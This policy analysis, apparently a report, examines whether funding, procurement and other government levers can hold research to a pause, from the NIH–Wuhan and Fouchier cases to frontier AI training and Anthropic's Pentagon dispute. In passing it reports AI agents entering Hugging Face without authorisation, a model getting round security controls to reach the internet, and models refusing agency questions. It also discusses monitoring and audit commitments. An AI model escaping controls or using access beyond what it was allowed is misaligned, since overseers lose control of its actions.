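Distance and politics mattered more after the pandemic began. On 19 April 2020 NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute, citing concerns that the institute might have been involved in releasing the virus. Five days later NIH ended the whole grant "for convenience", a reason that grant rules did not allow. In July it restored the grant and immediately suspended it, asking EcoHealth to provide records and arrange for outside inspectors to visit the institute.

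In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance for copies of the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files behind two years of results from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth's subaward agreements gave it the right to examine such records, and it forwarded the request, but the institute did not provide them. An NIH official acknowledged to federal auditors that the institute might never do so.

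EcoHealth objected that NIH had stopped payments to the institute 18 months before asking for the notebooks, and that tension between the two governments had cut off contact between the scientists. The auditors replied that EcoHealth still had a duty to ensure access. EcoHealth did have that duty, but it no longer had any payments to withhold from the institute.

The auditors could check financial records in New York much more easily. They disallowed $89,171 of EcoHealth's spending, including a $5 alcoholic drink on a hotel bill, and EcoHealth repaid the money.

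### Suspension and debarment

NIH told EcoHealth in August 2022 that it was ending the subaward to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. HHS, NIH's parent department, could also debar the institute, which means excluding it from federal awards for a fixed period. HHS suspended the institute on 17 July 2023 and debarred it on 19 September, according to the list of documents in a later HHS notice (2024). It set the debarment at ten years instead of the standard three, partly because HHS's emails to the addresses on the institute's website had bounced, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS pulls all federal funding from Wuhan Institute of Virology*.

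The debarment took little from the institute, which had received no NIH money since July 2020, according to an HHS statement quoted by Good Morning America. The institute could still do any research that China allowed and someone else would fund.

EcoHealth had much more to lose, because it relied mainly on government contracts, grants and private contributions. HHS suspended it in May 2024 and proposed to debar it from contracts and grants. EcoHealth sent HHS four responses between July 2024 and January 2025 (HHS, 2025). On 17 January 2025 HHS debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak eleven days earlier, according to *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025), a press release from the Republican-led House Oversight Committee, which had investigated them.

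As in the case of Martin Cline, the UCLA professor who treated patients abroad, the government could punish the American party more easily than it could control the work. Fear of similar punishment may make other American institutions more careful about which foreign laboratories they fund, but it gives the foreign laboratory little reason to cooperate once the money has stopped.

### From supervising to refusing

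The auditors wanted NIH to supervise foreign work more closely. NIH had already told EcoHealth in August 2022 that, if its grant continued, it would have to arrange an inspection of each foreign laboratory every six months and report twice a year. These terms would last at least three years.

Section 6627 of *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, became law on 29 December 2022. It forbids the health secretary to fund certain pathogen research by foreign institutions in countries of concern. The secretary may lift the ban only after a review of federal policy on such research, and must give Congress 15 days' notice. Because Congress imposed the ban, an agency cannot waive it the way it could waive its own conditions.

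President Trump's 2025 order and the July 2026 policy extended the refusal to more agencies and more research. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, names China and Iran as countries of concern and cites the research by EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute as an example of what the order should prevent.

| | 2022 statute | 2025 order | July 2026 policy |
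|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must refuse to pay** | HHS | All federal agencies | All federal agencies |
| **What research** | Pathogens of pandemic potential and listed select agents | Dangerous gain-of-function research | All life sciences research |
| **Where** | Facilities in countries of concern, if a foreign institution does the work | Countries of concern, and countries without adequate oversight | Countries of concern, and anywhere else abroad if the institution or researcher is "of concern" |

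Under the 2026 policy, a harmless study of rice in a country of concern would lose its federal money, and so would an experiment on a dangerous virus. The definition of life sciences research also includes building or renovating high-containment laboratories, so American agencies may not help pay for these either. Officials had until 17 November 2026 to list the institutions and people of concern, but they have to publish it only "as appropriate". A university might therefore plan a project in a friendly country without knowing that the government objects to one of its foreign partners.

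Elsewhere, before an agency funds research that could threaten health or security, it must assess the risk and the foreign institution's ability to supervise the work. Laboratory D can therefore still exist in many countries.

In May 2025 NIH also announced that it would issue no more awards containing foreign subawards until it had a new system, under which the foreign institution would receive its own award linked to the main grant. This would give NIH the direct relationship that it lacked with the Wuhan institute and make the money easier to trace. It would not give NIH a right to enter a foreign laboratory, and a laboratory that no longer sought NIH funding could still ignore its requests.

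None of these measures binds Laboratory E. In a joint statement on the 2026 policy, HHS and the Department of Education only encouraged other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research and adopt strong safety standards.

### What the government gives up when it stops paying

An agency that stops paying a laboratory also loses the right to demand its reports, see its records and set its safety rules. Any work that continues with other money then follows only local rules, whether or not the loss of funding caused it to move abroad. NIH made a similar point in 1976, when it rejected a complete ban on funding recombinant DNA research.

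The Wuhan case partly supports NIH's argument. While NIH was funding work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the American organisation EcoHealth visited regularly, and NIH could require it to report any virus that grew unexpectedly well. NIH eventually learned of the disputed result only because EcoHealth owed it a report. After the payments stopped, the institute ignored requests for its notebooks.

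But NIH made poor use of those rights. It did not notice for more than five years that EcoHealth was breaking a federal law that required it to report its subawards publicly. A few hundred thousand dollars also gave NIH little influence over a state institute, particularly once the institute's government had political reasons not to cooperate. An agency that keeps paying in those circumstances is funding research it cannot check.

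Refusing funding therefore makes most sense where a government is likely to block access to records. It has a greater downside where laboratories cooperate and need American money, because conditions on that money might work. The 2026 policy roughly follows this distinction by banning funding in some countries and requiring an assessment in others. The ban is harder to defend for low-risk research in countries of concern, where the United States loses contact with scientists and gains little safety.

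When the United States refuses to fund research abroad, it can also miss out on knowledge that it cannot easily get at home. In 2020, NIH awarded EcoHealth another grant to study why outbreaks of Nipah virus, which bats carry, seemed to happen only in western Bangladesh. Researchers have to do much of that work in Bangladesh.

### Rotterdam: American money and Dutch law

Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam was also taking American money when it altered the H5N1 bird flu virus. DutchNews' *Controversial bird flu virus will be published in Science after all* (2012) reported that his team had made the altered virus "on behalf of an American institute". The American stop-work orders of October 2014 reached him too.

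American officials had found it harder to control his results, and their biosecurity advisers cleared a revised paper on 30 March 2012. The Dutch government, which had learned of the project from the American debate, wanted to decide for itself whether the paper could leave the country. The government saw an export licence as "the only instrument available", according to slides published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021).

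The licence requirement came from European Union rules on exporting goods and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses, which apply whoever funds the research. In April Fouchier said he would send the revised paper to *Science* without a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence later that month. If he had published without one, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). An American funder could have withdrawn his funding but could not have prosecuted him for publishing.

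His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research, and scientists objected that the government was censoring them. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that similar Dutch H5N1 studies would also need a licence before publication (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). An appeals court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence, so the courts never settled whether a government may require one for such a paper.

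The Dutch rule was broader than a funding condition because it also covered laboratories without American money. But it controlled only the export of the results. Fouchier had already made the virus, and the licence law gave the government no say over whether he made it.

### Countries whose laws bind every laboratory

Other European laws cover the experiments themselves. Britain's Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations came into force in August 1978, while bills to regulate private laboratories were failing in Congress. Anyone who planned to carry out genetic manipulation had to notify the workplace safety regulator (the Health and Safety Executive) and a national advisory group. This applied to companies as well as universities, whether or not they received public money.

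Ministers made the regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, a general law that already protected workers and the public, so Parliament did not need to pass a new statute. American officials had found no clear equivalent in US law in 1977.

Britain has replaced the regulations several times, most recently in 2014. A laboratory must now tell the regulator about its premises before first using them for genetically modified organisms. It must also assess the risk of its work and place it in one of four classes. Work in the two highest classes cannot start until the regulator consents. Inspectors can enter a laboratory, take samples and order dangerous work to stop, and breaking the rules is a crime. The CDC said it lacked such powers in Reedley.

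EU Directive 2009/41/EC sets similar requirements for genetically modified micro-organisms, including viruses. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each country passes its own rules and appoints its own authority to enforce them. The Dutch rules therefore applied to Fouchier's experiments both before and after the American stop-work orders. If he had replaced his American funding in 2014, he would no longer have been bound by its conditions but would still have had to comply with Dutch law.

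If Laboratories A, B and C were all in Britain, the same regulations would bind them, along with any British laboratory in the position of D or E. If American funding ended, a British laboratory would lose a sponsor and the United States would lose its right to ask questions, but a regulator with legal powers would remain. Losing American conditions therefore matters less in countries like Britain than where local rules are weak or unenforced.

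These laws address only some of the problems that American officials have tried to solve with funding conditions. They deal mainly with genetically modified organisms, so a country needs other rules for natural pathogens. They also require laboratories to contain an experiment's risks, but generally do not require anyone to judge whether its value justifies those risks, which American reviewers have done since 2017. A British regulator could therefore consent to a well-contained experiment that no American agency would fund.

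## How much of frontier AI training could a federal funding condition reach?

A federal funding condition could reach almost no frontier AI training (the training of the most capable current models), because private companies pay for nearly all of it. The leading developers sell to the government but do not depend on it. Anthropic's largest known federal contract, for example, comes to less than 1% of its yearly revenue. Agencies can still press a company as its customer. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, and Anthropic refused.

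### Who pays for frontier training

Developers train these models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that they own or rent. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own many of these data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totals the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion, including $220 billion at Amazon and about $200 billion at Google. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the total close to $750 billion and reports that, between July and September, Google, Meta and Amazon spent more cash than they took in. Google's parent company and Meta plan to sell new shares to help pay for the spending.

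Only part of this money goes to training. The totals include Amazon's warehouses, for example, and many data centres run finished models for customers.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). It had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to its share-sale prospectus, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

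OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, depends more on investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. If both figures are right, OpenAI spent about $21 billion in three months, and investors covered more than half.

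Companies also own most of the machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies held about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers in their worldwide count, up from 40% in 2019. Governments and universities held the rest, and the American government owned only some of that. The count covered only a minority of the world's capacity.

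Federal spending on AI research is small by comparison. *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (Petersen, 2026) reports that agencies requested $3.1 billion for AI research in the 2024 financial year. NITRD, the federal office that tracks computing research, separates projects mainly about AI from projects in other fields that use it, so the total depends on which ones officials count.

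Newer commitments are larger. In January 2026 the White House's science adviser pledged $5 billion for AI in science, according to Scientific American (2026), while telling Congress that overall federal research funding would fall. In April the White House proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers (Buntz, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, 2026). Since 2024 the National Science Foundation has also offered researchers computing time through a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource. Companies donate some of its capacity.

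### What would stop if every federal award stopped?

To estimate how much frontier AI training the government could reach by suspending every federal AI award, we can start by dividing the federal money by what the companies spend. The table does this in four ways, all of which overstate the government's share.

| Federal money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI research request for 2024, $3.1 billion | Lowest estimate of the four companies' capital spending in 2026, $720 billion | 0.4% |
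| That request plus the $5 billion pledge and the $1.2 billion for supercomputers | The same $720 billion | 1.3% |
| One year of Anthropic's Pentagon contract, $100 million | Anthropic's yearly computing costs at the rate of early 2026, $17.9 billion | 0.6% |
| The whole Pentagon contract, $200 million | Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026, $35 billion | 0.6% |

The first two rows count all federal AI research money as spending on frontier training, but nearly all of it goes to universities, national laboratories and the agencies' own scientists, who do not train frontier models. The second row also adds sums from different years, some of which may overlap. The third row counts every dollar Anthropic would receive from the Pentagon as spending on computing. The true share of frontier training that would stop is therefore close to zero.

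The last row is a test of dependence on federal money. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026), a machine-written news summary, dates Anthropic's Pentagon contract to July 2025 and values it at $200 million. The summary misdates a later event in the same dispute, but its figure matches the ceiling Anthropic announced at the time, $200 million over two years. OpenAI, Google and xAI received Pentagon contracts with the same ceiling that summer. For OpenAI, $200 million is 0.5% of annualized third-quarter revenue.

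The government's share of Anthropic's revenue shrank quickly. The contract's ceiling equalled more than 4% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. A year later, Anthropic was taking in $4.6 billion in about four weeks.

These figures leave out classified contracts and federal customers who use Claude through another company. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google. But ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that no single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026. Even if the government's share were several times larger than the known contract suggests, the company could survive without that revenue.

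A frontier developer is therefore in roughly the same position as Laboratory C, since it is a company that can lawfully do the work with its own money. It is much easier to find than the Reedley laboratory, and it has some federal income to lose, but very little.

An AI version of the 2014 pause would also be hard to define. If agencies paused only projects that used enormous computing power, the pause would cover hardly any university projects. If they lowered the threshold to include them, they would stop much harmless work while companies went on training far larger models. Some of the paused research would be about how AI systems fail and how to make them safer, so a badly drawn pause could leave the public knowing less about the models that caused the concern.

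### Could the government use its purchases instead?

NIH made one grant bind a whole university. The government could try something similar through a procurement condition, a requirement it places on companies that sell to it. Agencies would buy AI only from developers that agreed to apply a rule to all their training, including training for private customers. The rule might limit the size of training runs or require developers to stop training when a government body asked.

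There are precedents for conditions that cover a whole company. In 1965 President Johnson required federal contractors not to discriminate in employment anywhere in the company, not only among staff working on the federal contract. The rule lasted until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2018 Congress barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, even if they use it only in their private business.

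Presidents can impose such conditions without a vote in Congress, but only for limited purposes. They rely on a 1949 law that lets them set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), an appeals court allowed President Carter to make contractors follow guidelines on wages and prices, since lower prices could save the government money. President Biden used the same law in 2021 to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19, but several appeals courts held that he had probably exceeded his power.

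A pause on training would be hard to defend under this law because it would not make the government's purchases cheaper and would delay better products. The government's best argument would be that a developer who trains recklessly sells unreliable products, but that supports testing the products more than halting the developer's other work. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the condition into a statute, as it did with Huawei. If it could agree on that, it could probably agree on a law that bound every developer directly.

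The First Amendment limit on funding conditions that govern speech outside the funded program might also apply if a developer could show that a model's outputs, or the developer's choices in shaping them, count as speech. The courts have not settled whether they do.

So far, presidents have mostly attached conditions to the AI products that agencies buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer could comply by supplying agencies with a separate version and leaving its other models unchanged. A pause would have to cover everything the developer trains, so the developer would have much more reason to refuse it.

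An AI developer would lose little by refusing a federal contract that required a pause. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, according to thezvi. The increase of about $5.2 billion was 26 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Nobody knows how much of that growth a pause would have prevented, but a developer that expected to lose even a small part of it would be better off giving up the contract.

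A developer that accepted the condition and then secretly broke it would face a larger penalty under the False Claims Act. If a court treated a whole $200 million contract as the government's loss, the company could owe $600 million plus penalties. That is still under 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September. The company could also sell to the government through a subsidiary, unless the condition covered every related company.

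A procurement condition might put more pressure on a developer than the value of its federal contracts suggests, because federal work can reassure other buyers, and firms that supply the Pentagon may avoid software that the Pentagon has rejected. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of this.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow access to Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected any government mission.

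Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, complained in an interview that Anthropic's terms kept the Pentagon from using Claude to develop weapons or manage a battlefield. He asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The interview is quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news article.

The talks collapsed in the winter. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for his department's contracts. He relied on two purchasing laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. The government normally reserves the "supply chain risk" label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

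Hegseth had earlier posted a broader threat online. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), his wording, taken literally, would have made the Pentagon's suppliers cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Nvidia, which sells Anthropic the chips it needs, also does business with the military. Such a rule would have threatened Anthropic's survival, even though the company could easily do without the Pentagon's money.

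The formal designation was much narrower. Anthropic said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. A company with a military contract could still use Claude for its other customers, and Nvidia could still sell Anthropic chips.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation made under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. She ruled that the Pentagon had broken that law and violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports her finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

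On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority decided that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not change the model after delivery. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy on AI safety. The Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before an exclusion, but the court treated this as harmless error.

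The judges relied on two incidents, though they did not think Anthropic meant any harm. Claude had declined some questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. In the Pentagon's view, a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the 2018 law, like the other law, required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

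On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November, the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

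### What the dispute did to each side

Eight months after the designation, Anthropic had not given up its two exceptions. It went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, with the designation still in place. In its prospectus, it warned that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The shares fell the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply chain risk, but they had been falling since the first hours of trading.

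Some customers probably left. The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and a contractor might find it simplest to stop using Claude altogether. Nobody has published the size of the resulting loss. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes this mainly to weaker models and stronger competition.

The break also caused problems for the Pentagon, which used Claude to support American operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. A buyer can't easily threaten a company whose product it needs. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer rely on a single provider.

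The dispute is an imperfect test of how a developer would respond to a funding condition that required a pause, because the Pentagon's demand concerned the use of a finished model and would not have slowed any training. Anthropic would probably have resisted training limits more strongly, because they would affect every product it sells. But it had staked its reputation on the two exceptions, and a developer less attached to its own restrictions might have given in.

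The Pentagon buys AI to use it, so it has reason to object when a supplier holds something back. If Congress or a president used purchasing rules to restrain training, the largest buyers would have to enforce rules that make their own tools worse. NIH had a similar conflict because it both funded and supervised research, but it at least shared the aim of keeping laboratories safe.

The appeals court's reasoning could in theory also support restraint. If the way a company trains a model can make the company a supply chain risk without any bad intent, a later administration might exclude a developer whose models had escaped their test environments. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) predicts that the ruling will let officials use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs, which is nearly the opposite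 of supporting restraint. In both cases, the law allows only exclusion from federal contracts, so the developer could continue training.

### Chips, land, power and loans

The AI industry gets benefits from the government other than research grants and sales. Some already carry conditions, but none of those conditions limits how large or capable a model a developer may train.

Chip subsidies come with the strictest terms. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, companies such as Intel and Samsung accepted billions of dollars to build factories in the United States. In return, they agreed not to expand most advanced chip production in China and other countries of concern for ten years, whoever paid for the expansion. The government can reclaim the whole award if a company breaks the agreement. The condition binds the whole company, and companies accepted it because the awards were large and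 Congress had set the terms in advance.

The recipients make chips, however, and do not train frontier models. The government could ask them to sell only to developers that follow certain safety rules, much as the 2025 order uses federally funded customers to influence DNA suppliers. But the companies have already signed their agreements, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, has received no factory subsidy. A chip maker might also repay its award rather than lose customers.

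In January 2025 President Biden told the defence and energy departments to lease federal land for frontier AI data centres. Companies would have to pay for construction, bring enough clean power to match their use and meet security requirements. President Trump revoked the order that July but kept the idea of offering federal land for data centres. A lease normally controls only what happens on the site, so a developer could do its riskiest training elsewhere. If the lease also restricted the developer's other work, the developer could build on private land instead, as most already do.

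A grid connection may be worth more to a developer than its price, because a large data centre can wait years for one. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider standard rules for connecting very large users to the grid, in order to speed connections up. The commission's powers concern fair rates and a reliable grid, so a court would probably reject a rule that made electricity depend on how a customer trained its models. State regulators also control many of the decisions about connections. A developer could avoid such a rule by building its own gas turbines.

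**Loans** have gone to power companies. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. Conditions on that loan bind the reactor's owner, not Microsoft. That month, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for the industry's borrowing, then withdrew the idea. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout.

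Taxpayers have good reason to refuse such a guarantee, because they would bear the losses if the industry had built too much. But a guarantee would give the government more influence over training than any of the other benefits would. Anthropic has agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing over the coming decade, according to a New York Times count cited by The Indian Express, and it must pay much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI is losing more than $10 billion a quarter. If investors stopped covering such costs, a developer might need public money to keep operating, and the government could then demand a limit on all its training as a condition of the rescue.

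## What else could hold privately financed AI developers to a pause?

As of early December 2026, no American law written for AI lets an official halt a private training run. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training voluntarily in the autumn and can resume when they choose. Several bills in Congress would create a power to stop training. Many Democrats want such a power, and their party takes control of both houses in January. President Trump, who can veto a bill, prefers to let the companies police themselves.

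### Pauses that developers chose

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for the company's own work, used to promise that the company would stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike a university, which cannot rewrite the terms of its NIH grant, a company can change its own policy whenever it likes.

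Incidents later that year gave developers new reasons to slow down. In July many of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without authorisation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists this among the breaches that led federal agencies to step up enforcement. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

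Even in August, frontier AI development had seemed to be slowing. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do this and no equivalent of race officials to enforce one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous dataset.

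*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of Amodei's statement. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to improve the model's alignment, or how well it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

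It will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to make later ones more capable. The wait is meant as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, is less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He expects the 14-day wait to do more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it. These figures come from his group's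 own model and are very uncertain, but a late start does slow progress less if researchers spend the interval improving their methods.

Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust, whereas in 2014 NIH at least knew which payments it had stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

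To make such promises easier to check, Anthropic committed in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI made the same commitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that the companies let evaluators in but have not given them everything they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. The biotechnology companies that sent their plans to NIH in the 1980s held back trade secrets for the same reason.

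The broadest voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results.

According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord creates no legal requirement, penalty or supervising agency. It doesn't name the auditors or set standards for them. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers commits a company to stop training. Officials were considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,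 Safety Promises*, but a law that copied its terms would require audits, not pauses.

### Do AI developers share the biotechnology companies' motives?

AI developers share some of the reasons biotechnology companies had for following the NIH Guidelines, but those reasons support testing and reporting more than a long pause.

**The threat of a law** is the motive that the drug industry and the AI companies share most clearly. The drug industry adopted the Guidelines while Congress was considering a law for private laboratories. The six AI companies signed the accord six days after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to halt advanced AI development. But the White House called the meeting, so the timing does not prove that the companies were responding to the bill.

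The threat has grown since. In one exit poll from November's elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Democrats to use hearings and subpoenas to find out how developers test and monitor their models.

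But some leading developers want a law. Amodei argues that only legislation can make every company comply, because a developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. The biotechnology companies had little reason to want a law, because the Guidelines burdened them so little.

**Local rules** could slow the growth of computing power, much as Cambridge's 1976 moratorium delayed experiments at Harvard. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, mostly because of worries about electricity, water and noise. But a town cannot easily control what a company trains, and a developer can look for a more welcoming town, as a biotechnology company could.

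**Product approval** gives developers little reason to comply with a pause, because an American developer needs no agency's permission to sell a model. In June Trump ordered officials to set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but participation is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

**Liability** should matter more, because the largest developers have a lot to lose in court, as the big drug companies did, and the damage from a cyberattack is easier to trace than a mild infection. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a White House group is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. Two bills described by Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers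 and operators of agents that hack into systems.

A court deciding whether a developer was careful enough would probably look at what other careful developers do, and none of them stops training for long. Liability therefore encourages a company to guard and test its models, but gives it much less reason to pause. The threat of liability is also weakest for a catastrophe, as it is in biotechnology.

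**Ties to universities** barely exist in a comparable form, because no grant rules follow computer scientists into industry. Pressure from employees may partly replace them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill. A developer that ignored its researchers on safety might lose some of them to a competitor, although that competitor would also be training frontier models.

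The NIH Guidelines stayed easy to follow because their rules were loosened. In AI, by contrast, the incidents of 2026 led developers to tighten their controls, and Anthropic delayed its next model because it had raised its own standard. Biotechnology therefore offers little evidence that AI companies would accept growing burdens for years.

### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whoever paid to train it. If training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

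Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate such models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $138 million. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.1 billion, so a fine based on that year could reach $1 billion.

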